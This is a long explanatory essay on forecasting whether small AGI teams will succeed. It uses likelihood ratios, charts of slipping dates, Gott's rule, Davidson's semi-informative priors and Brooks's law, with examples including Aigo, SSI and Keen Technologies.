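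Making the parts work together usually comes near the end, and for an AGI design it may be the hardest task. In Goertzel and Wigmore's example, a team that has finished eight of ten parts has a badly impaired system. If those eight parts work separately but nobody has tried to combine them, "80% done" describes only the easier part of the job.

### Progress stated as a child's age

Voss describes his system's progress as a child's age, currently about four. This sounds more informative than a percentage because everyone knows roughly what a four-year-old can do. It also makes the rest of the project sound easier than it may be. A child grows up without anyone redesigning their brain, but a program at the level of a four-year-old may need new ideas to reach the level of a ten-year-old.

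The scale assumes that machines gain abilities in the same order as children do. But computers could do arithmetic too hard for most adults long before they could recognise a cup. Adams and colleagues decided against putting their list of abilities in order because different AGI designs develop the same abilities in very different orders. GPT-4 would have seemed like an adult in a conversation about history but would not have remembered it the next day, since it scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

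Adams and colleagues used the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages of childhood for their roadmap. Between about two and six, children can picture and talk about things that are not in front of them, but they can't yet combine these ideas in a consistently logical way. At about six, they begin to reason about classes and numbers. Voss's current work, moving the system from a four-year-old's level to a five-year-old's, therefore falls within one of Piaget's stages. Evidence that the system had learned the next stage's kind of reasoning, without a programmer building it in, would be more informative than another one-year advance.

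It can be hard to tell whether a system learned something or its makers put it there. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues separate three sources of a system's behaviour: its fixed design, the knowledge its developers gave it, and the knowledge it learned. They warn that a good performance may reflect clever work by the developers on the knowledge they supplied. They suggest measuring how much extra knowledge, training or redesign a system needs for each new task.

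For Larch, an outsider could record the staff hours needed to prepare the system for each new game. If the first three games take 400, 380 and 410 hours, the staff are doing the learning. If they take 400, 90 and 15, the system probably has some general ability. The outsider should choose the games, so that the later ones are not just easier.

Loosemore suggested judging a system by its whole history of learning rather than by its latest skill. Goertzel pointed out that a developer could fake that history by programming the adult abilities first and revealing them gradually. Nothing in Voss's account suggests this happened, but the possibility is another reason for an outsider to choose the lessons.

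Voss's own figures give a different estimate of the remaining work. With the 50 extra people he wants, the team would have 62 members, and 18 to 24 months of their work comes to about 93 to 124 person-years. The system has taken less than ten person-years so far, not counting earlier versions, so by this measure the team has done at most about 10% of the work. Describing the system as having the mind of a four-year-old suggests more progress than that.

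### Research problem or engineering problem?

Voss also writes that his team is "definitely not at a research stage" and has moved to full development. If he is right, most of the remaining work is laborious but routine, and his schedule deserves much more trust.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when AGI had reached that point. They focused on governments, which might start an enormous AGI project once they thought money alone could finish it, but most of their reasoning also applies to a single team. They call how easily people can divide a problem and work on the pieces at the same time its "surface area". In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on nuclear weapons and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into pieces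 such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, so a huge budget made the work much faster.

Levin and Maas list six signs that a problem is becoming ready for large-scale engineering. The table adapts them to one team.

| What to look at | Research problem | Engineering problem |
|---|---|---|
| List of remaining tasks | Nobody can say what is missing | Finishing every task on the list would finish the system |
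| Effect of more resources | A guess | The team has measured how results improve with more data, computing or training |
| What new money would buy | Mostly researchers who might have ideas | Mostly computers and other things that anyone can buy |
| Obstacles | Everything waits for one uncertain advance | The team can try several solutions at once |
| Speed of feedback | Months or years to learn whether an idea works | Hours or days |
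| Behaviour of insiders | They would not know how to use a much larger budget | They seek a much larger budget and can explain what it is for |

Voss's project has some signs from each column. He says his team has clearly identified tasks for the 50 new people, and that it tests and improves the system in quick cycles. But he would spend the money mainly on people, and he expects them to solve "a great number of specific problems". Levin and Maas note that doubling the number of researchers doesn't reliably double the number of advances. Voss has also published no measurements that would let an outsider check whether the project needs 50 people, rather than 20 or 500.

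Well-funded insiders can also misjudge how far along they are. Between 1983 and 1993 the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose aim Levin and Maas compare to AGI. They think the agency mistook a research problem for one that was ready for engineering.

They also consider the possibility that AGI will never become a large engineering project, because some cheap discovery in mathematics or brain science might suddenly make existing technology sufficient. They think this is less likely, but it would give a small team its best chance against a rich competitor, since a dozen people can have an idea as well as a thousand can. A founder's predicted completion date would also be least reliable in this case. A small team can plausibly claim either that it may find the missing idea or that it has a reliable schedule, but it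 needs much better evidence to claim both.

### Signs an outsider can check

An outsider usually can't inspect the system, so the forecast has to rely on what the team shows and does. The table gives a likelihood ratio for each of seven signs. All the percentages are judgements, because there are no successful small teams to measure, and another forecaster could reasonably halve or double some of the ratios.

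| Sign | Chance of seeing it if the team will finish | Chance if it will not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team reports meeting a milestone that it declared in advance | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| An outside examiner confirms a milestone that needed a new idea | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The team's own design does well on a fresh public test | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| Programmers keep adding code | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
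| Other researchers repeat an experiment from the team's papers | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| The staff doubles within a year | 50% | 35% | 1.4 |
| A senior researcher leaves | 40% | 55% | 0.7 |

Teams that eventually fail still meet many of their milestones, as the Cyc and OpenCog teams did, so a milestone that takes only steady work should get a ratio not far above 1. A milestone is more informative if it requires the system to do something nobody knew how to make it do, such as learning from a textbook without help. Like the final test, it also needs an outside examiner. A ratio of 3 would raise a forecast of 7% to about 18%.

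A new public test with unfamiliar tasks gives stronger evidence because the team could not have built its system around them. Goertzel conceded in 2011 that this kind of test has promise. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on it until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a sudden jump, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment", and improve steadily from there. If he is right, a low score today is weak evidence of how far along the team is, but a sudden rise would be important.

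The latest version of ARC-AGI, which uses games without instructions, is a suitable test. Older versions are less useful because developers have had time to study them. The result counts only if the team's own design produced it. A team that sends each puzzle to a rented model should get a ratio of 1, since any other team could do the same. The ratio in the table is only 5 because somebody might write a program that is very good at puzzles and nothing else. A ratio of 5 would raise a forecast of 7% to about 27%.

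Code activity mainly shows that the team still exists. A rewrite produces a lot of new code, and both Cyc and OpenCog went through one. Reading the code is better than counting changes, because a reader can check whether a part the founder describes has been written or is just an empty file. But even with access to everything, a reader can't tell whether the system still needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

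One programmer, whom reading OpenCog's code had not made cautious, thought that existing work of that kind would lead to AGI in one to two decades, or in five years with unlimited money. The programmer's shortest estimate, two years with unlimited money, was for their own unpublished simplification of OpenCog's design, which nobody else could check.

A paper that only describes a design is weak evidence of progress, because it is almost as likely to come from a team that will fail as from one that will finish. An experiment that other researchers have repeated is better evidence, though it may concern only one small part of the system. Companies have good reasons to keep their best results secret, so a lack of papers is not strong evidence of failure.

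Hiring shows that somebody with money believes in the team. Levin and Maas similarly argue that when a whole laboratory suddenly seeks and attracts far more funding, it has probably found a way to use the money. But investors also back famous founders before there is anything to inspect, and a team can hire because its work is going slowly.

Departures are also ambiguous, because people leave successful projects after arguments or better offers as well as leaving failing ones. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024, and OpenAI has stayed at the front of the field. The 0.7 covers only what a departure suggests about the design. In a very small team, losing someone may also make an exit more likely, as it seems to have done for several projects in the 2017–2020 survey.

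A forecaster can't simply multiply the ratios when one event causes several signs. Suppose an examiner confirms Larch's milestone, investors read the report, and the staff doubles. Multiplying the milestone's ratio of 3 by the staff growth's ratio of 1.4 would raise the forecast from 7% to 24%. But the investors were reacting to the examiner's report, which the forecaster has already counted, so the 18% given by the milestone alone is closer to the right answer.

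### Safe Superintelligence and Keen Technologies

Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 to build one product, an AI that is both safe and more capable than people. SSI has a small staff but a lot of money. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites reports in *The Economist* that SSI has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia.

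Outsiders have had very little evidence by which to judge SSI's progress. When Nvidia announced its investment in July 2026, Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) noted that SSI had no product and had given no public demonstration in two years. It had also published no research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), and for most of that time its website had little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for a job.

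Such silence is common among the new research laboratories founded by well-known AI researchers. Singh cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 of these "neolabs", which raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and nearly half had published no code, so SSI's failure to publish code is weak evidence about whether its design works.

SSI had about 20 employees in mid-2025, and Gross left that July, according to Longterm Wiki. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports that it had more than 50 employees by August 2026. Using the ratios above, the growth and the departure almost cancel out.

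Nvidia's decision to invest is more interesting because the company said it had first been given "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research (NVIDIA, 2026). In the same joint announcement, Nvidia said the deal would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The previous November, he had argued that AI was returning to an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. Going by Levin and Maas's signs, he was now claiming that at least part of SSI's problem had become engineering.

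But Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes expected much of its investment to come back as chip orders. There might have been an 80% chance of Nvidia investing if SSI was going to succeed and a 60% chance if it wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Together with the hiring and the departure, this would raise a forecast of 7% to about 9%, without accounting for what $8 billion can buy.

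In August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said that its first model would come out that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, said he had access to the most important new model of the year but did not name its maker. Others described a model that could keep learning after its training, and reporters linked these clues to SSI. In October, Singh's account of SSI described its funding and aim but still mentioned no released model. Investors profit when other people believe in their company, so such hints should be given a likelihood ratio close to 1 until somebody outside can use the model.

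Keen Technologies, video game programmer John Carmack's AGI company, lost two researchers in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton and his collaborator Khurram Javed left to found Oak Lab. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He and Javed want to build a system that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

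Sutton praised Carmack and Keen and described his new direction as only "slightly different", so there is no sign that he left because Keen was failing. His view of the technology is more relevant to a forecast. He had just been working inside the company when he wrote that current deep-learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", which describes a research problem.

The two researchers left together for the same new company, so a forecaster should count their departure once. The ratio of 0.7 would lower a forecast for Keen from 7% to about 5%. A forecast for Oak Lab would start at the base rate, and Sutton's reputation should not raise it much, because he has publicly said the field still lacks the ideas his company needs.

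## Updating when dates slip or nothing is shown

Small teams seldom give outsiders new evidence to judge. More often, the founder announces a later date or another year passes without a result. A forecaster can calculate how much either should change the forecast, but each calculation depends on assumptions that can easily be false for an AGI project.

### Plotting a founder's dates

When a founder has given several completion dates, a forecaster can plot them to see how fast the schedule is slipping. The horizontal axis shows the day of each statement, the vertical axis shows the stated completion date, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. If the team keeps to its schedule, the points form a flat row that reaches the diagonal on the promised day. If the date slips by eight months every year, the points climb more slowly than the diagonal and eventually reach it, but if it slips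 by a year every year, they climb as fast as the diagonal and never reach it.

The Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet's *Developing a Milestone History Monitor* (2008), a guide for project managers, recommends plotting milestones on this chart too. If an early milestone slips but a later one doesn't move, somebody should investigate, because later milestones usually depend on earlier ones. Suppose Larch's founder moves "learns from a textbook" from 2027 to 2028 but still promises AGI by the end of 2029. The founder should be able to explain why the remaining work will now take a year less.

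To find where the points will meet the diagonal, the forecaster needs only the time remaining at each statement:

years until they meet = years remaining now ÷ yearly fall in years remaining

OpenCog's roadmap had about nine years left in 2011. Goertzel's forecast for its successor, Hyperon, had about six left in July 2020. The remaining time fell by three years in nine, or a third of a year per year. At that rate, the last six years would take 18, and the remaining time would reach zero around 2039.

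Two points can't support a date that exact. Both statements gave ranges, 2019–21 and five to seven years, and the calculation above uses the middle of each. The lines meet around 2030 with the late end of the first range and the early end of the second, and around 2084 with the opposite ends.

Adding a data point that doesn't belong can make the result worse. Robitzski (2018), in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, reports that Goertzel told a conference in Prague that human-level AI would arrive on 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, which is now only days away. Adding that date to the chart would suggest that his forecast did not slip at all between 2018 and 2020, since both statements point to 2026. But he was joking, and he may have meant the whole field. His serious forecasts for the field have moved earlier. Between July 2020 and January 2026, his estimate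 of the time remaining fell by about ten years.

The calculation also assumes that every date refers to the same system. Hyperon is mostly a rewrite, so the 2011 and 2020 dates refer to different systems, and one date for each isn't enough to fit a line. A forecaster should end the old line at the rewrite and start a new one. OpenCog's failure to meet its nine-year schedule is still a reason to distrust Hyperon's six-year schedule, but a forecaster can't tell from the chart how many years to add.

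### The telescope that launched before the line said it would

Even a long record can give the wrong date. The explain xkcd page *2014*, about a comic by Randall Munroe, lists the planned launch dates of NASA's James Webb Space Telescope. In 1997 NASA planned to launch it in 2007, and by mid-2018 the plan was March 2021. Munroe fitted a line to 15 of these dates. The time left until the planned launch was shrinking by about a third of a year per year, the same rate as OpenCog's.

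| Forecast in mid-2018 | Launch date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's own plan | March 2021 | Nine months too early |
| Line through all the dates since 1997 | 2026 | About five years too late |
| Line through the last three dates | Never, because the plan was slipping by more than a year per year | Wrong |

The James Webb Space Telescope launched on 25 December 2021, earlier than its past delays had suggested, because the work had changed. NASA's early dates had depended on technology that engineers still had to develop, but by 2018 they had solved most of the problems that needed new ideas and were mainly assembling and testing existing parts. If a small AGI team has reached that stage, a forecast based on its old rate of slipping will be too late. If the team still lacks an idea it needs, the old rate is a better guide than the founder's newest date. According to the Tasmanian guide,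 very innovative projects often begin with over-optimistic plans that stabilise after some time.

The line also ignores exits, so the forecaster should use its date only for the cases in which the team finishes.

Records of smaller slips can improve a forecast, at least for ordinary software. Kula, Greuter and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Prediction of Delays in Software Projects*, studied 4,040 projects at the Dutch bank ING. They divided each project into ten milestones, recorded how much work the team postponed at each one, and found four recurring patterns of delay. A model that updated its forecast after every milestone beat models that relied on information available at the start, and its average error fell from about 19% of the planned duration to about 4%. But the researchers left out unfinished projects and the most extreme delays, and the bank's projects usually took three to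 twelve months.

People's own estimates may not improve as a project goes on. *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) found that at one software company, the uncertainty in estimates stayed nearly the same throughout a project. An outsider may therefore learn more from a record of every slip than from the founder's latest estimate.

### How much longer a project will go on

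If a founder has given no dates, the forecaster may know only how long the team has been working. Whether a long history means the end is near depends on how the durations of such projects are distributed.

In an exponential distribution, the hazard rate is constant, so the expected remaining time never changes. Human survival at extreme ages seems to follow this pattern. *Human life is unlimited* (2017) found that a constant death rate after the age of 110 fitted the data well, which implies that someone aged 113 can expect to live as many more years as someone aged 110.

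In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the durations form a bell curve. The hazard rate rises to a peak and then falls, so the expected remaining time eventually grows. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found that this distribution fitted how long facts in a database stay current. One reason is that the database mixed short-lived and durable facts, and once the short-lived ones had dropped out, those that remained were mostly durable. A group of AGI projects may behave the same way, with fragile teams closing early and well-funded or stubborn ones carrying on.

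Under a power law, the remaining time grows in proportion to the time already spent. The table gives the median remaining time for each distribution. The exponential and lognormal examples both have a median total time of five years, and the lognormal has a fairly wide spread (a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm).

| Years so far | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
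| 2 | 5 years | 4.3 years | 2 years |
| 5 | 5 years | 4.8 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 6.0 years | 10 years |
| 20 | 5 years | 8.3 years | 20 years |

The power-law column follows Gott's rule, which the physicist J. Richard Gott proposed in *Nature* in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose an outsider comes across a project at a random moment in its life, when it has lasted *t* years out of an eventual total of *T*. The share of its life that has passed, *t* ÷ *T*, is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The project will last at least *x* more years if *T* is at least *t* + *x*, which means that *t* ÷ *T* is at most *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*). Since every fraction is equally likely, the chance of this is:

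chance of lasting at least *x* more years = *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*)

If *x* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so the median remaining time equals the time already spent. A five-year-old project has a 50% chance of lasting another five years and a 33% chance of lasting another ten.

Gott first used this reasoning at the Berlin Wall in 1969, as Farnam Street's *Copernican Principle* recounts. He assumed a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence, in which case it would stand for another one-third to three times its current age. The Wall was eight years old, which gave a range of about three to 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

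The rule assumes a power law in which the chance of lasting at least *T* years is proportional to 1 ÷ *T*. This makes the average infinite, so the rule uses a median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien civilisations might last, starts instead from an average. If the average remaining time is always *a* times the present age, the chance of lasting at least *T* years must be proportional to *T*^−(1 + 1/*a*). With *a* = 1, a ten-year-old project would have an average of ten years left but a median of only about four, because a few very long-lived projects would pull up the average.

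### Lasting is different from succeeding

Gott's rule estimates how long a project will last, whether it ends in success or failure. Peter Voss founded his company in 2001, so the rule gives it an even chance of still existing around 2051, but that is no evidence that it will have built AGI by then. If 7% of AGI projects end in completion, and completions happen at the same ages as other endings, a five-year-old project has a 50% chance of ending in the next five years but only a 3.5% chance of finishing its system in that time.

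A founder's persistence may be reasonable without being a sign that success is close. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, analyse a researcher who can invest in several projects, only one of which might lead to the innovation. In their model, a researcher who starts the search should never stop before finding the innovation, and may never find it.

The rule also fails when the outsider knows something about how long such projects usually last. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains that Gott's argument works for a project of unknown age. Once the outsider learns the age, the right method is to take their earlier beliefs about total duration and rule out every duration shorter than the age. This gives Gott's formula only if those beliefs followed his particular power law.

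In 1999 Caves tested the point by collecting the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would die before then. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six had died by 2008, so Caves would have won $6,000.

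The philosopher Bradley Monton at first criticised Gott's argument, in Monton and Roush's *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001). By 2005 he thought it mostly right when no other information is available, and he later defended it with Brian Kierland in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. Caves also accepts Gott's argument for something with no known timescale, so the two sides agree more about when it is useful than the titles of their papers suggest.

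AGI projects do have known timescales, such as how long the money will last and how soon the founder might retire. Suppose a company started six months ago with enough money for three years. Gott's rule gives a 50% chance that it will end in the next six months, while the exit rate for companies in the 2017–2020 survey gives about 3%. Outsiders also mostly hear about a team when it launches, raises money or announces a date, rather than at a random moment.

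### Allowing for a project that will never finish

A forecaster who thinks a team's approach may never work can use the years without completion to update that belief. Let *q* be the initial chance that the approach will never work. If it does work, suppose the time to completion is exponential with an average of *m* years. After *t* years of work without completion:

chance of never = *q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) × e^(−*t*/*m*))

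The last term is the chance that a project that will eventually finish takes longer than *t* years. If such projects take five years on average, that chance is e^(−10/5), or about 0.135, at ten years. Starting from even odds, the chance that the project will never finish is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135), or about 88%.

| Initial chance of never | Average time if it works | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
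|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 5 years | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 50% | 20 years | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 93% | 20 years | 94% | 96% | 97% |

Ten years without completion raises the chance that the team will never finish from 50% to 88% if a working approach should take about five years on average, but only to 62% if it should take about 20. The same ten years are therefore stronger evidence of failure when a founder keeps promising AGI within a few years than when the founder always said it would take decades. In the last row, which starts from the 7% base rate, ten years without completion changes the forecast little because the forecaster already expected the team to fail.

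The formula works badly when a sound project could not have finished early. With an average of five years, it implies that 18% of sound projects finish within the first year, which is absurd for AGI. The forecaster should replace e^(−*t*/*m*) with a better estimate of the share of successful projects that take longer than *t* years. Suppose no sound project can finish in its first eight years, and those that finish take five more years on average. After ten years, the chance that the project will never finish is then about 60%, instead of the 88% the original formula gives. The previous estimates of how strongly silence counts as evidence used the same years, so the forecaster should use one calculation or the other and not multiply the results.

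A founder may say that the team is closer than ever because it has ruled out so many ideas. This can be true even as the team's overall chance of success falls. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* describes a document that may be in one of eight drawers. The chance that it is in any of them starts at 80%, and after *n* empty drawers it is (8 − *n*) ÷ (10 − *n*). After seven empty drawers, that chance has fallen to 33%, but the chance that the document is in the next drawer, now the only one left, has risen from 10% to 33%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) describe the same effect in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* and call it psychologically counterintuitive.

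The founder's argument works only if the team has a short, fixed list of ideas. If the list grows as fast as the team works through it, like Larch's list of tasks, the next attempt is no more likely to succeed than the last.

### Setting a rate when nobody has succeeded

When no similar project has finished, both the average time to completion and the initial chance that the project never finishes are guesses. The base-rate calculation avoided guessing by starting from a uniform prior. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows why this prior is too optimistic for AGI. With one-year trials, it gives researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, falling to 83% for two-year trials and rising to 99% for one-month trials.

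Davidson instead chooses the chance of success in the first year by looking at other difficult goals. If that chance is 1 in *N*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*). This version gives a 50% chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years, so choosing *N* is much the same as choosing a median.

Davidson considered several kinds of evidence. Eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached had taken a median of 75 years, although counting only successes makes such goals look easier than they are. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. For AGI, he settled on a starting annual chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. The 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 lower that estimate only slightly, to 1 in 364. A forecaster who starts with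 a low chance already expects many failures, so each one changes the estimate little.

That calculation alone gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's overall estimate of 8% also measures progress by researcher-years and computing power. It includes a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, which works like the "never" in the formula above. He found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

The same method can replace the uniform prior for small teams. The table shows several starting chances updated on the 190 project-years without a completion, then combined with the survey's exit rate of 6.8% a year.

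| Chance in the first project-year | Chance per year after 190 failures | Chance that a project ever finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (uniform prior) | 0.5% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

Starting from Davidson's central estimate therefore cuts the 7% base rate by more than half. Even the lower figures may be too high for one small team, because Davidson chose his range for a year of work by the whole field, and the team does only a little of that work. A forecaster who keeps 7% should treat it as near the top of the range before considering evidence about the particular team.

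Davidson lists many of the method's weaknesses. It ignores how capable AI systems already are and how fast they are improving, which is the evidence that has changed most since 2021. It also assumes the same underlying chance of success in every trial. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps, the chance began very low, rose to a peak and slowly declined. The two models agreed to within a factor of two after a few decades, but the difference matters for a small team that is only three years old.

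One reader went further, commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report, that a "first trial" had no clear meaning and that the whole approach was "useless". Davidson's choice of *N* partly answers this, because a forecaster can set *N* from the chance of success within, say, 20 years, and the length of a trial then hardly matters. But the forecaster still has to choose that chance. Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argued that interest in AI forecasting grows as AGI approaches, so anyone making such a forecast is probably close to AGI's arrival. This is a version of Gott's argument with more observers at later dates. Even if it is right, it supports an earlier date for the field and gives no reason to expect a particular small team to finish.

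### When a delay is not bad news

A forecaster can also react too strongly to a delay. In July 2020 NASA moved the Webb launch from March to October 2021 because of the pandemic. The cause was clear and had nothing to do with whether the telescope would work. Webb launched less than two months after the new date. In the last weeks, NASA postponed the launch by four days after a problem attaching the telescope to the rocket's adapter, two days because of a communications fault and one day because of weather. Short delays with specific causes are to be expected when a project is nearly finished.

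Likelihood ratios can express the difference. Suppose Larch announces a one-year delay because a supplier delivered its hardware late, and the hardware has now arrived. If such a delay is equally likely for teams that will finish and teams that won't, the ratio is 1. The date moves by a year, but the chance of ever finishing stays at 7%. Now suppose Larch gives no reason for the delay. If 30% of teams that will finish announce an unexplained one-year delay, and 60% of teams that won't finish do, the ratio is 0.5 and the chance falls to about 4%.

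A milestone can outweigh the delay. A milestone that needed a new idea had a ratio of 3. If an outside examiner also confirms that Larch has reached one, the combined ratio for the delay and the milestone is 1.5, and Larch's chance of success rises to about 10%.

Even when the cause of a delay is known, the forecaster should expect the delay to continue until the cause is gone. If a founder blames a lack of money, the team will keep slipping until the money arrives. How often the founder has had an excuse also matters. If a supplier, a lawsuit and an illness have each delayed Larch by a year, the forecaster should expect a fourth problem, even without knowing what it will be.

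### Leaving room for a breakthrough

Some successes follow years without visible progress. Mathematicians had failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years when Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. He had worked on it for about seven years, mostly in secret, so an outsider would have seen no progress. Other mathematicians then found a gap in the proof, and he needed another year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor. A forecaster who treated either the silence or the delay as conclusive evidence of failure would have been wrong.

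But people remember Wiles because he succeeded. Many others spent years on the theorem and produced nothing, and from outside their silence looked the same as his. His example shows that success after a long silence is possible, but not how likely it is.

Past failures are weaker evidence when their causes may have changed. Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Ignoring the drought and giving every team an equal chance each year would have given them 26%. They won in 2005. Players and owners keep changing, so hardly anything about a baseball team stays the same for 79 years. Likewise, if an AGI project has replaced its design and most of its staff, a forecast should give less weight to its early failures. If the project has the same people and design as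 ten years ago and still lacks the same idea, those failures should count in full.

A forecast can leave room for a late breakthrough by assuming that some successful projects are very slow. In the earlier example, ten years without completion lowered the chance of success from 50% to 12%. If one in ten of the projects that eventually succeed can't finish in the first ten years, the chance falls only to 18%. The forecaster should choose that share before the team goes quiet, because otherwise they may be tempted to raise it each time the team misses another date.

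## Allowing for money, staff, AI tools and competitors

Founders who explain how they will speed up usually talk about hiring. Peter Voss's forecast of 18 to 24 months for his company, Aigo, depends entirely on it, because the period starts only when about 50 people join the present 12. His figures imply a much later date without those hires.

### One job, two team sizes

Voss's plan amounts to 93 to 124 person-years of work, which would take the current team of 12 about 8 to 10 years. Counting from around the start of 2026, when Voss published his estimate, they would finish between late 2033 and spring 2036.

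The slower schedule also leaves more time for the company to fail. About 6.5% of companies exit each year. At that rate, Aigo has nearly a 90% chance of lasting 18 to 24 months, but only a 50–60% chance of lasting 8 to 10 years. Even a forecaster who accepted all of Voss's figures would therefore give the unfunded team little better than even odds of finishing.

The arithmetic assumes that people and months are interchangeable. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, Brooks argues that this holds only for work that people can do without talking to each other, such as picking cotton. Programmers have to coordinate, and if everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that must do so. Twelve people make 66 pairs and 62 people make 1,891, so Aigo would have about five times the staff and nearly 29 times the pairs.

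Most companies avoid the worst of this by splitting staff into groups that work on separate parts. That may be harder for Aigo, because Voss wants learning, memory and reasoning to share one way of representing knowledge. A change made to improve one part could affect all the others.

Newcomers also need training, and only the existing staff can give it. Brooks describes a job planned to take three people four months, with a milestone each month. They take two months to reach the first milestone, and their manager adds two more people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so training takes up three person-months, and the team has to divide the work again. The product ends up as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks drew his law from such cases: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

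With one trainer for every two newcomers, 50 new people would need 25 trainers. Aigo's 12 staff could train them all in a little over two months if they stopped their own work and each newcomer needed a month, but an unfamiliar kind of AI system may take longer to learn. A few lost months matter less in a two-year plan than in a four-month job, so Voss could still reasonably hire despite Brooks's law, but his 18 to 24 months should be counted from some time after the new staff arrive.

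Finding and absorbing 50 people would take time too. The book's *Notes and References* cite an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30% a year. At that pace, Aigo would need more than six years to reach 62 people, and it would complete the 93 to 124 person-years of work before then, in four or five years. Small companies can often grow faster, but few grow by 400% at once. The same notes advise long projects to expect 20% of their staff to leave each year. A team of 62 would therefore lose about 12 people a year, as many as Aigo has now.

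### What larger teams actually produce

Studies of open-source software disagree about how much extra people add. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), by Gote and colleagues, covers 201 GitHub projects and finds that output per person falls as teams grow. People produced most when they worked alone by six of its eight measures of productivity, and in teams of seven or 19 by the other two.

Sornette (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found the opposite in open-source projects with five to a few hundred active developers. Output grew roughly as the number of developers to the power of 4/3, so doubling the group typically multiplied output by 2.5, though projects varied widely. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a third analysis, limited to projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output also grew faster than staff, but less so once a team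 passed ten members, as Aigo's already has.

The table shows what different patterns would mean for Aigo. The middle column assumes Voss measured the remaining work at his current team's pace. The last column assumes he has already allowed for the effects of team size, and that 62 people can finish in 18 to 24 months.

| How output changes with team size | Time for 62 people | Time for 12 people |
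|---|---|---|
| In proportion to staff | 18–24 months | 8–10 years |
| Each person half as productive in the larger team | 3–4 years | 4–5 years |
| Sornette's rate | 10–14 months | 13–18 years |

The second row is a problem for a founder who blames a lack of money. If a large team would be as inefficient as that row assumes and Voss has allowed for it, his 12 people could finish in four or five years without new funding. If he hasn't allowed for it, the funded team would need twice as long as he says. He could show which column applies by publishing the list of tasks behind his estimate.

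Volunteers on open-source projects come and go as they like, so none of these studies is a close match for a company. For a team with a new design, the first or second row seems safer to use than the third. The third depends on people prompting each other to do useful work, and 50 newcomers can't do much of that until they understand the system.

### The chance that the money comes

A forecast that depends on funding needs a probability for the funding:

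chance of finishing = (chance of funding × chance of finishing if funded) + (chance of no funding × chance of finishing without it)

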